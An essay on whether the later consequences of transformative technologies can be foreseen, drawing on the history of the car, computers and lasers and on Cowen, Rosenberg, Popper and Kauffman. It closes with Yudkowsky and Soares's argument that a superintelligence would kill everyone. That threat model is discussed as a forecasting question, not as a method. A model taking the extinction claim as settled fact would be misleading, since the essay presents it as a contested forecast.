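# Can the later consequences of a transformative technology be foreseen at its outset?

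## What it means to foresee a technology's consequences

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what a new technology will be able to do, how people will use it, and how that use will change society. Much of the disagreement in the field concerns major inventions at their outset, the period between the first working demonstration and wide use. People who live through such a period often describe the early uses well, but it is much less clear whether they could also have predicted what those uses would lead to forty or a hundred years later. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument the philosophy news site Daily Nous discussed in *Thinking about Life with AI*, expects AI's effects to be as unpredictable as those of fire or the printing press.

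The car is the usual example. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that it was easy to predict an automobile in 1880, but that "it is very hard to predict a traffic problem". *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces how other science-fiction writers refined the remark. Robert Heinlein said in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois said that most science-fiction writers could predict the car, some could predict the drive-in cinema, and hardly any could predict how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour.

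A car that carries its owner to the next town is doing what its maker sold it to do. A traffic jam requires many cars on the same road at the same time. A suburb requires cars, paved roads, builders and cheap land outside the city. The politics of oil requires all of these, plus governments whose citizens cannot get to work without fuel.

### Four questions about the car

Foreseeing a technology's consequences can involve four questions: whether it will work, what people will use it for, what that use will change directly, and what those changes will produce together. Near-term effects follow directly from a technology's first uses. Compounding consequences come later, when earlier effects build on one another or combine with other inventions and institutions.

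By 1900 it took little foresight to say that the automobile would work. An August 1899 newspaper report, *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, already described the self-propelled vehicle as an established part of everyday life. It was still unclear which type of car would dominate. According to the Richmond Fed, when the US Census Bureau first counted motor vehicles in 1900, manufacturers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 with internal combustion engines. IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025) reports that the industry expected all three types to have a role.

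The public foresaw how cars would be used before the manufacturers did. The historian James Flink found in *The Car Culture* that predictions of a cheap, reliable car for the masses were commonplace soon after 1900, years before Ford brought out the Model T in 1908. People at the time also understood the most obvious near-term effect, that cars would replace horses. New York's horses left an estimated 2.5 million pounds of manure on the streets every day, and the city carted away about 15,000 dead horses a year. Fewer horses would mean less manure and fewer carcasses, and that is what happened. *The Horseless Age*, the first American motoring journal, predicted in February 1896 that motors would also make city streets more peaceful, as Greg O. recounts in *Greg O's Garage*. That was a fair guess for one rubber-tyred car compared with one iron-wheeled cart on cobbles, but it did not follow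 that a street full of cars would be peaceful.

Congestion is the clearest example of where this kind of reasoning failed. According to Flink, people expected traffic and parking problems to disappear because a car took up half the space of a horse-drawn vehicle and, unlike a streetcar, could steer around obstacles. A writer in *Scientific American* argued in 1896 that traffic as a whole would flow more smoothly if cities took up the streetcar rails, laid asphalt across the full width of the street, and left motor vehicles free to overtake. This may well have been correct for the traffic of 1896, but the writer treated the volume of traffic as fixed, when cheap cars were going to change it.

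In *Asking the wrong questions*, the technology analyst Evans describes a mistake similar to the one about cars, in a 1990 report by the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography. Its analysts correctly expected that people would have home computers, that a network would connect them, and that data would cross national borders. They concluded that the volume of international telephone calls over dedicated circuits would go up. Instead the internet took over, and telephone calls now travel on it. As with the streetcar rails, the individual expectations were sound, but the analysts fitted them into a framework that was about to be replaced.

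Planners who formally assess technologies try to look beyond direct effects. *Technology assessment of future intercity passenger transportation systems* traces chains of consequences from primary impacts to secondary and tertiary ones, for as long as the original cause seems to have a significant influence. This improves on considering only direct effects, but a chain doesn't describe a traffic jam well, because a jam arises from the combined effects of many separate car purchases.

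Some people foresaw that the car would bring suburbs, although suburbs are usually listed with traffic jams among its unforeseen consequences. Flink reports that Americans expected a suburban property boom to be one of the car's benefits; one writer imagined factory workers going home in the late afternoon to little farms twenty or thirty miles out. In *Anticipations*, H. G. Wells (1902) assumed that people will not spend more than about an hour travelling each way between home and work, so the size of a city depends on how fast they can travel. If *v* is the distance a person can cover in an hour, the area within reach of the centre is π*v*². On foot, *v* is about four miles, which gives some fifty square miles. On horseback, the radius is six or eight miles. A cheap journey at thirty miles an hour, which Wells thought a very moderate estimate, gives more than 2,800 square miles, over fifty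 times the area of the walking city. He concluded that by the year 2000 a Londoner might choose a home almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

Wells expected people to respond to the new speed by moving house, whereas the *Scientific American* article allowed for changes in vehicles but assumed that people's habits would stay the same.

The consequences of oil were harder still to foresee. Edwin Drake, who drilled the first American crude oil well in 1859, wanted kerosene for lamps and threw the gasoline away, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *History of gasoline*. Forty years later, gasoline cars were noisy, smelly, and had to be cranked by hand. Ford's cheap mass production and the self-starter did much to help them overtake steam and electric cars during the 1910s, and by 1920 there were nine million gasoline vehicles on American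 roads. The self-starter is a modest example of a complementary invention, a second invention without which the first has little of its eventual effect. In 1900, anyone trying to predict the politics of oil would have had to expect the least common of the three engines to succeed, and then predict something about the states that would come to depend on its fuel.

### The event, the kind of event, and the balance

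Forecasts also differ in how specific they are. Some predict a particular event, with a date or a quantity. Others predict only a kind of event, such as cities spreading outwards, and still others predict whether the result will be good or bad on balance. The same forecaster can do well at one level and badly at another.

In late 1900 Colonel Albert Pope, then the leading American manufacturer of both bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years the large cities of the United States would have more automobiles than they then had horses. He was very probably wrong about the timing. Flink gives 458,500 registered motor vehicles for the entire country in 1910, and American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago* puts the number of horses in New York alone at about 120,000 in 1908. But Pope was right about the kind of change that was coming, and within another ten years it had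 gone well beyond his forecast.

Wells did something similar with roads. He reasoned that slow horse traffic would hold up fast motor omnibuses, so their owners would press for separate roads. These would be wide, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges where routes branched. He thought the surface was likely to be good asphalt, and even more likely to be some quite new substance. Apart from the new substance, this is recognisably a motorway. He also supposed that private companies would build these roads, and that an English reader might learn from the magazines of 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them. In fact, such networks came decades later, and governments built most of them.

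Wells expected all this to be pleasant. He pictured bright, swift machines crossing a countryside that kept its charm, its hedges and its wild flowers. A 1922 essay in The Saturday Evening Post's *Highways to Heaven* predicted that wide boulevards would be cut through the narrow streets of American cities, and treated them as essential to progress. Mitchell Gordon, whose book *Sick Cities* was reviewed in American Heritage, described much the same development after it had happened. He saw scattered populations, public transit virtually eliminated, and a nationwide traffic jam. These writers largely agree about what kind of change the car brings but disagree about its value.

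Hindsight does not settle that last disagreement, so forecasts that a technology will be good or bad on balance are hard to score. Flink lists serious drawbacks of the car that he believes no one foresaw, including exhaust fumes more dangerous than horse manure and a total bill for cars, fuel, roads, insurance and accidents well above that of any conceivable trolley and railroad system. He still calls the car culture a vast improvement on the horse and rail culture it replaced. The car looks much worse when compared with a system of trains, buses and trucks, which Flink thinks would have been more efficient. Few forecasters who call a technology good on balance specify the alternative they are comparing it with, although the forecast can't be judged without one.

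### What counts as having foreseen something

A search through enough old documents can turn up a precursor for almost anything. In February 1828 the English sporting artist Henry Alken published *The Progress of Steam*, a print of Whitechapel Road in London as it would supposedly look in 1830. The dealers Sanders of Oxford note that it is a satire, and its targets were people who made prophecies about steam. Steam vehicles have taken over the street, one of them with its own cafeteria, and black smoke hangs over the scene. The print resembles the motor traffic and air pollution of some seventy years later, but Alken gave nobody a reason to expect them.

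A stricter test is needed. Someone has foreseen a consequence if they stated it at the outset, gave a reason for it, and put it clearly enough that events could have proved them wrong. Without a reason, a correct forecast may be luck or a joke. The statement must be clear because a vague enough one fits any outcome. An examiner at the United States Patent Office remarked in 1901 that belief in an assured future for the automobile was common but "usually vague". The 1922 essay came too late to count as foresight at the outset, because millions of Americans were driving by then and New York and Chicago had already begun rebuilding.

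Wells's forecast of the spread of cities counts as foresight. The 1896 *Scientific American* article also made a clear, dated and reasoned forecast, but it was wrong. Pope gave a number, a deadline and a reason of sorts, which was that 15,000 of his bicycle agents were demanding cars to sell.

One dated page is enough to show that somebody foresaw a consequence, but showing that nobody did would require a search of everything written, which no one has carried out. Heinlein was careful to say only that he knew of no such writer. Flink stated flatly that no one envisioned the full cost of mass car ownership. His claim deserves weight because he read widely in American newspapers and journals, but a single article could overturn it.

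If the article does turn up, it would establish that someone made the prediction, but for anyone who has to make a decision, it matters more whether a contemporary could have known whom to believe. The SF Encyclopedia lists many inventions that science-fiction writers anticipated, but concludes that the list proves very little, since for every correct prediction a dozen were wrong. A reader in 1902 faced the same difficulty within one book. Wells was right about suburbs, but he also expected moving platforms to carry city crowds within thirty or forty years, doubted that flying would ever seriously modify transport, and put the future populations of London, St Petersburg and Berlin at well over twenty million each. Neither Berlin nor St Petersburg has come anywhere near that. He called both the population forecast and his forecast of trucks, private cars and motor buses "fairly safe", so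 his tone was no guide to which was right. He also admitted that he had earlier published the opposite view, in which London kept multiplying and packed its people into gigantic tenements.

Knowledge of the industry was also a poor guide to whose prediction to trust, because the people who had it often had a financial interest in the outcome. Pope was well informed but sold cars, and the livery stable owners who dismissed the car as a fad of the idle rich made their living by hiring out horses.

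A reader in 1902 could still check Wells's argument. His rule about the daily journey fitted the walking cities of the past and the railway suburbs already growing along the lines out of London. He was using what forecasters call a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the likely outcome of a new one. His was the set of cities whose transport had become faster. The *Scientific American* writer in effect compared the car with earlier replacements for existing vehicles, and got a different answer. Both comparisons seemed reasonable, and much of the argument over foresight is about how to choose between such classes before the outcome is known.

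The choice is harder with a general-purpose technology such as steam power or electricity, which many industries use and which prompts further inventions within them. The car mostly just moved people and goods, yet few people worked out how its effects would combine. When every industry adds its own inventions, there are far more effects to combine. Cowen calls the extreme case radical uncertainty, in which nobody can attach informative probabilities to the possible outcomes. A forecaster could not then say even that spreading cities were more likely than crowded ones.

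There are two main views. The first is that people cannot usefully foresee the compounding consequences of a transformative technology at its outset, because those consequences depend on too many later inventions, choices and accidents. The second is that people at the outset cannot foresee the path (the sequence of events that brings about the change) but can sometimes foresee the endpoint (the state that results).

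## The view that later consequences cannot be foreseen

Tyler Cowen stated this view bluntly in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his economics blog, Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody is good at predicting the long-term or even medium-term outcomes of radical technological changes, although people can predict the short term imperfectly. He included experts in this, naming Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. His evidence was fire, the printing press and fossil fuels, whose early users, in his view, had little idea of what was coming.

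Cowen was writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely, and he concluded that society should go ahead with AI. He also gave a psychological reason for distrusting pessimists. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so stories about destruction are short and easy to tell. A story in which a society absorbs a new technology involves many adjustments, and it is hard to see in advance how they would fit together. People who reason about the future for long enough will therefore find bad outcomes increasingly easy to picture, however likely they really are.

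This is a fair warning about a bias, but the case for agnosticism is incomplete, because the low probability of each detailed future doesn't settle how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a forecaster imagines a thousand detailed futures and gives each a probability of 0.1 per cent. The probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent if 200 of them end in it, and 0.2 per cent if two do. Cowen could answer that nobody knows how many of the thousand end badly. But then he has no grounds for calling existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", as he does in the same post, because that is an estimate.

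Other writers share his doubts about foresight but not his conclusions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, calls the record of predictions about disruptive technological events abysmal and advises readers to ask what a forecaster stands to gain. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* (Programmable Mutter), says people cannot make even the hedged predictions about AI that they make about well-understood phenomena.

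### Cowen's own forecasts

Cowen's 2023 post contains two long-run forecasts, that AI will cause great upheavals in people's fortunes and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Daily Nous objected at the time that it is already a bold prediction to call AI as unpredictable as fire or printing and very likely to overturn most people's plans. The forecast of a net benefit is bolder still, since it requires some idea of how large both the good and the bad will be. Cowen supported it by pointing out that fire and printing turned out well on balance. If those precedents are good enough to support a favourable forecast, the long run is at least partly predictable.

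In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen predicted that AI would raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. In a later conversation published by Sana Labs, he put normal American growth at about 2 per cent and said AI would raise it to 2.5. Over forty years, that would leave the economy roughly 22 per cent larger than it would be without AI. His reason was that government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations, which he guessed make up half the American economy, might take thirty years to use AI well. He expected "a tough slog, like the printing press, like electricity", so he was now using the printing press, his main example of unpredictability in 2023, to predict how fast AI would spread.

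He still declined to forecast other matters. He told Patel that people would resist AI once it began to change the world they had grown up in, and that he had no prediction of how that fight would go. On EconTalk (2026), a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, he said in February that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have told farm workers that some of their descendants would be podcasters, and that people today are in the same position. When asked about mass unemployment, however, he answered "Absolutely not." Fortune (2026) reported in May that he told a conference in New York that AI will change most jobs but will not bring mass unemployment.

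These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Cowen told Roberts that economics has better models than politics does. Standard economic theory implies that when an economy produces more, it also generates the income people use to buy the output, whatever the new jobs turn out to be. He knows of no comparable theory for predicting how voters or regulators will behave. On this account, foresight depends more on whether a sound general theory covers the outcome than on how far away the outcome is. This position is more defensible than the one he took in 2023, but much narrower. It allows anyone who thinks they have a sound theory to claim foresight, including the people he was arguing against. They can also reply that economists built their theory from economies in which machines could not do most human work.

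Cowen went further in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026). He challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to buy put options, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that such a bet would be pointless if everybody were dead. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include an intermediate period of alarm in which an investor could collect. This may be right, but it is a claim about the order of events leading to a catastrophe, which is the kind of thing that, according to his radical agnosticism, nobody can foresee.

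### Rosenberg's account of the causes

Cowen's precedents do not explain why foresight should fail, but the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who studied technological change at Stanford, offered an explanation. Stanford News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says* reports a June 1994 talk in which he said that the future had been "obviously not obvious" to people who saw the major inventions of the twentieth century arrive. He gave his full account in 1996 in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, where he argued against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the first successful introduction of an invention resolved the big uncertainties and left only imitation. Rosenberg thought that new uncertainties begin at that point. Decision-makers then often lack even a slightly informative probability distribution over the outcomes, and he suggested that "ignorance"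 was a better word for this than "uncertainty".

Later consequences are hard to foresee partly because new technologies start out primitive. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube lasted two years on average, one would fail about every hour. People who saw little demand for computers in the late 1940s may have been right about machines like ENIAC, but according to Rosenberg, they failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable computers would become.

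Rosenberg's example of this mistake is Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, who he says rejected the idea of a large market for computers. In the popular version of the story, Watson predicted in 1943 that the world would need about five of them. His biographer Kevin Maney looked for the remark and found no speech, document or contemporary article containing it. A likely origin is a shareholders' meeting in 1953, at which Watson's son said that IBM had expected five orders for a new model on one sales trip and got eighteen. Rosenberg's version is more cautious than the popular one, and other people at the time did think that a few computers would be enough, but the Watson quotation should not count as evidence.

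Aircraft engines are a better-documented case. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called gas turbines impractical for aeroplanes. It judged that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing piston engines weighed little more than one pound per horsepower. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the estimate was too high by a factor of nearly forty. This was a serious error, but it concerned whether the engine would work, not its later consequences. It was also partly due to ignorance of existing work, since Frank Whittle had already run a jet engine on a test bed in England in 1937.

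Even a device that works well may have no known use. The laser came out of pure research and did not obviously replace anything, so nobody could estimate its market from the market for an older product. Medicines show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and later found them useful for more than twenty conditions, including some unrelated to the heart. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, *The New York Times* reported it on an inside page and suggested only that it might improve hearing aids.

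The laser also needed a complementary invention. Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser, recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered to communications. The lawyers were right about the telephone system of the time. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, but not in a form that could carry telephone calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. Rosenberg notes that even in 1981, an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre optics.

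Rosenberg adds that an important invention increases demand for whatever it lacks, so people start looking for the missing pieces. Cheap electricity led to a search for ways of using it, which produced an electrochemical industry almost at once and widespread use of electric motors much later. This makes the lawyers' position less hopeless than it sounds, because a forecaster could have expected both the search and some success, even without knowing what people would find or when.

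When a technology eventually requires a whole new system, people tend to see it at first as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was unsuitable for a canal. J. J. Carty, the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, predicted in 1915 that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string wires. Bell's telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy".

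Factory electrification shows how long a new system can take to raise productivity. An owner who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came from rearranging the machinery, which no longer had to stand where a central engine could drive it. This usually meant redesigning the factory, so owners of sound older buildings had good reason to wait. Only 25 per cent of American factories used electric power in 1910, but 75 per cent did by 1930. Rosenberg dates the electric age from the dynamos of the early 1880s and counts about forty years before factory electrification significantly raised measured productivity.

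He then used this history to make a forecast. Computers had so far done little for measured productivity, but the microprocessor was only a quarter of a century old in 1996, so the great economic benefits might still be to come. The economist Luc Soete, replying at the same conference, doubted that forecasters could learn much about computers from electricity. He argued that the price of information processing had fallen much faster than the price of electricity, so computers should have spread faster too. American productivity growth did speed up in the second half of the 1990s, though one success is weak evidence that the method works. Still, Rosenberg was willing to forecast from a single precedent even though he thought forecasters lacked informative probabilities.

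Many inventions start as solutions to narrow problems. Eighteenth-century engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Later improvements let it power textile factories and ironworks, then railways and ships. For a time it also generated electricity, which had many uses of its own. Before the Civil War, Americans used steam more for transport than for manufacturing. An engineer trying to drain a mine probably could not have foreseen these uses.

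The effects on other industries are even harder to anticipate, because the people who understand the invention usually don't work in them. Rosenberg suggests that computers did at least as much for air travel as the aviation industry's own research did. They replaced many wind-tunnel tests, helped to design wings, flew the aircraft much of the time, trained pilots and ran the reservation system. Combined with weather satellites, they also found routes that he thought saved airlines more than a billion dollars a year in fuel. To predict this, a computer engineer in 1950 would have needed to know a good deal about airlines and to foresee weather satellites, which did not yet exist.

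Rosenberg's last reason is that somebody has to identify a need for the technology. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, pictured steamship companies, newspapers and navies using it to send private messages between two points. When somebody first proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of computing at Harvard, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing. By then J. Lyons, a British catering company, had been running office work on its own computer for about five years.

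These causes also interact, and Rosenberg thought that even historians looking back know very little about how. Suppose a consequence needs seven conditions to hold, and a forecaster knows that each has an 80 per cent chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. If they always hold or fail together, it is 80 per cent. If at least one always fails, it is zero. A forecaster who doesn't know how the conditions are related can therefore conclude only that the chance of all seven holding is between zero and 80 per cent.

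Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also replied to Rosenberg, thought the list left out resistance. Opponents of Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine and John Kay's flying shuttle burned down the inventors' workshops and forced both men to flee. Regulators and courts can also stop an invention. An engineer's forecast of what a machine can do will miss such resistance, and Cowen told Patel that he had no prediction about this kind of conflict.

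### What the cases can and cannot establish

Rosenberg called his evidence "anecdotal", but defended it by saying that he had deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. This choice is a problem because he also said that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail.

If an expert calls every one of a thousand inventions minor, and ten of them eventually transform the economy, the expert is right 99 per cent of the time. A historian who looks only at those ten will find the expert wrong every time. A better expert might give each of the ten a one-in-four chance of transforming the economy, and each of the others one in a thousand. This expert knows a great deal but would still have said that each of the ten would probably be minor, so a historian cannot tell from a collection of quotations about the laser, the radio and the computer which kind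 of expert was speaking.

Soete suspected that the selection went further, because historians may be most interested in technologies whose effects were surprising and pass over important ones that developed roughly as people expected. This is hindsight selection, which means choosing past forecasts for study because they are already known to have come true or failed. Soete asked for a complete list of major technologies, drawn up by a stated rule, before he would accept the general conclusion. He also thought that uncertainty varied between fields. Drug research proceeds largely by trial and error, whereas chip designers had been following a fairly steady path of miniaturisation. Someone who knew of that path in 1996 had a reasonable idea of how powerful computers would become, and so a partial answer to the problem of primitive first versions.

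Rosenberg's cases also tend to record what one prominent person thought, which doesn't show that nobody foresaw the use. Rosenberg himself supplies the best counterexample, David Sarnoff, who imagined radio carrying news and music into every home and eventually into cars. Historians usually date his proposal for a "radio music box" to 1915 or 1916, several years before regular broadcasting began. This counts as foresight by the test in the previous section, since Sarnoff stated the use early and clearly and had a reason to expect that people would pay for it. He later led RCA, where he helped make his forecast come true.

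The video recorder is a less clear example. The American firms RCA and Ampex first thought of it as equipment for television stations, but some American developers, like their Japanese competitors, saw a much larger market in people's homes. The Americans lacked confidence that they could make the machine cheaply enough, while Matsushita and Sony had that confidence because of their manufacturing experience. Since developers on both sides foresaw home use, a failure of imagination explains very little in this case.

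Most of Rosenberg's evidence concerns whether a device would become good enough and what people would do with it. Very little of it concerns what widespread use later did to families, cities or governments. Many of these effects depend on a particular use, so people who do not foresee the use often cannot foresee the effects. People who could not foresee broadcasting, for example, could not easily have foreseen its effects on politics. But some effects depend only on a general property that several devices could supply. Wells's forecast that cities would spread depended on cheap, fast travel, which steam cars, electric cars or better trains could all have provided, so he could be right without predicting which of them would succeed.

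### Arguments that some foresight is impossible

Historical cases can show only that people have often failed to foresee a technology's later consequences. Karl Popper, Alasdair MacIntyre and Stuart Kauffman each argued that some of this failure is unavoidable, however clever the forecaster.

Popper, a philosopher of science, gave his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief that history follows laws that would allow social scientists to predict its course. He started from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because someone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, and show that it was correct, would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least insofar as it depends on new knowledge.

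The argument holds for the content of discoveries. Nobody in 1960 could have written down how to make a fibre that carries telephone calls across an ocean unless somebody had already worked it out. But Popper allowed that some social prediction is possible. An economist, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

A forecaster can predict an effect without knowing which discovery people will make if almost any discovery that did the job would have that effect. For example, a forecaster could predict that international calls would become much cheaper, since better cables, satellites or fibre could all have brought this about. If only some discoveries would have the effect, a forecaster who doesn't know which one people will make can't know whether the effect will follow. The prospects of communications satellites depended on later discoveries in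 this way. They looked excellent until the 1980s, when fibre unexpectedly took over much of the work that people had expected satellites to do.

Popper's argument therefore rules out very few predictions about the kinds of effects a technology will have, although it gives a reason for caution about all of them. A later discovery may cancel an effect that looked certain, and nobody can list future discoveries in advance to check for this. Estimating how often this happens requires historical evidence.

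MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, retold the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future when one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains the rim, spokes, hub and perhaps the axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. He could not predict the invention without describing it, and describing it was most of the work of inventing it.

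MacIntyre's example of the wheel depends on how detailed the description is. A Stone Age forecaster could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. This would have been a useful prediction, and it could have been wrong, but making it would not have required inventing the wheel. Wells made a forecast of this kind when he guessed that roads would get some new kind of surface. The example also concerns a time before the invention exists. At the outset of a technology, the first invention has already been made, so MacIntyre's argument applies only to the further inventions on which the technology's consequences depend.

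MacIntyre had other reasons for thinking social life unpredictable. People can't reliably predict decisions they have not yet made. They also act on their guesses about one another, and may deliberately mislead anyone trying to predict them. And small accidents sometimes have large effects. These reasons apply to the kinds of effects a technology has as well as to inventions, so they are a stronger objection to long-range forecasting than the wheel example. Whether a government permits a technology, for instance, may depend on a few people who are each waiting to see what the others do. But MacIntyre also thought that much of social life was predictable, since people keep to schedules and their behavior shows statistical regularities that hold even when nobody can explain them. Wells relied on one such regularity, the habit of living within about an hour of work.

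Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that no procedure can generate a complete list of a thing's uses beforehand. His usual example is a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish, and the owner could rent out the spear for a share of the catch. Kauffman claims that the number of such uses is indefinite, and that they have no natural order in which knowing one use leads to the next. Many uses also depend on other objects and institutions, such as a rental market, that may not exist yet.

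He sees the same thing in evolution, where an organ that serves one function often comes to serve another. One of his examples is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish level in the water and, he believes, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Mokyr compares inventions like the Walkman to this process. Sony combined existing batteries, magnetic tape and headphones to provide music for people out walking, which hardly anyone had thought of doing.

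If Kauffman is right, a forecaster can't list all the possible uses of a technology, and so can't assign a probability to each of them. This is a stronger kind of ignorance than not knowing which of several known uses will succeed.

Forecasters can address some questions about the future without foreseeing every use of a technology. Nobody can list all the sentences that English speakers will say tomorrow, but anyone can safely predict that most will be short. Similarly, average commuting distance will either rise or not rise, even if people use a technology in ways that nobody has imagined. A forecaster can assign probabilities to those two outcomes and be right or wrong about them.

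But someone has to think of asking about commuting distance. Kauffman's argument does show that a forecaster can never be sure of having asked all the important questions. For example, hardly anyone seems to have considered how the car would affect courtship. Allowing for a question nobody has thought of is much harder than attaching low confidence to an uncertain answer.

Mokyr borrows Kauffman's idea that technological change became self-sustaining with the Industrial Revolution, after which "all bets are off". Yet he also says that evolving systems can settle into only a limited number of states, and that the choice among these is not completely random. He accepts negative predictions too. If a mutation produced a 300-pound insect, a biologist could be confident that it would not survive. Mokyr says that narrowing the range of possible outcomes in this way is not prediction, but that seems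 too strict. A weather forecast also narrows the range, and predicting that one outcome will not happen can be as useful as predicting that another will.

Forecasts of totals, such as economic growth, also narrow the range of possible outcomes. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) observes that electrification, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet profoundly changed living standards over the last 150 years, but that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate of the American economy. Someone who had assumed that growth would continue at its usual rate would have forecast it well without foreseeing any of these inventions, but would have learned nothing about particular ones such as antibiotics. The economist Robin Hanson reasons in this way about AI in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology.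 He accepts that the details of AI's future applications are hard to predict, but is fairly confident that its large economic effects will take decades, because those of earlier general-purpose technologies did.

The arguments of Popper, MacIntyre and Kauffman do not apply to such a forecast, since it does not describe any future invention or use. But it does depend on the new technology resembling the old ones in the relevant respect. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) looks to history for guidance about AI but admits that this is somewhat odd, because a transformative technology is by definition new. If AI comes to do most of the work of invention, for example, it would differ from electricity in a way that directly affects growth, and a century and a half of steady growth would be a much weaker guide.

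## The view that the endpoint can be foreseen when the path cannot

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast the outcome of advanced AI without assuming that it will resemble electricity or any other earlier technology. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for about twenty years. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone will die. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", their word for bringing about a chosen result.

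Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when this would happen, who would build the machine, or how it would kill people. In the book's introduction, which has an online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, they call such questions hard calls. An easy call is a forecast that is safe to make once someone looks at the question the right way. They think humanity's fate after superintelligence is an easy call, and that competent forecasting is largely knowing which calls are easy. The reviewer in *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary, accepts the argument but would add "probably" before "dies".

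Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's simplest examples, a lottery ticket and an ice cube. A person who buys one ticket will almost certainly not win, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will go.

These two forecasts are easy because nearly all the possible outcomes are of one kind. Almost every ticket loses, and the heat has spread through the glass in almost every arrangement of the molecules. Anyone making a similar forecast about AI has to show that nearly all the possible outcomes of AI are also of one kind. Yudkowsky himself wrote in his 2008 essay *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that propositions about the future that seem forced should be relatively rare.

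### The chess case

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on chess, where one side is trying to bring about a particular outcome. Stockfish, a chess program, plays far better than any human. As they explain in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a person would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves. But anyone can predict that it will beat an ordinary player.

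Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence*, another essay from 2008. He imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster at chess. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore does not help him predict any move. It only makes him more confident that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

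Chess ratings let us quantify this confidence without knowing any of the moves. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the standard Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. A club player rated 1,500 who faces an engine rated 3,500 should expect about one point in 100,000 games. But the ratings come from past games, and there are none between humanity and a superintelligence.

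The forecast also requires knowing what the player wants. If somebody has paid Kasparov to lose, the prediction that he will win is wrong, even though he is as skilled as ever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. One commenter on the essay pointed out that thermostats work similarly. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

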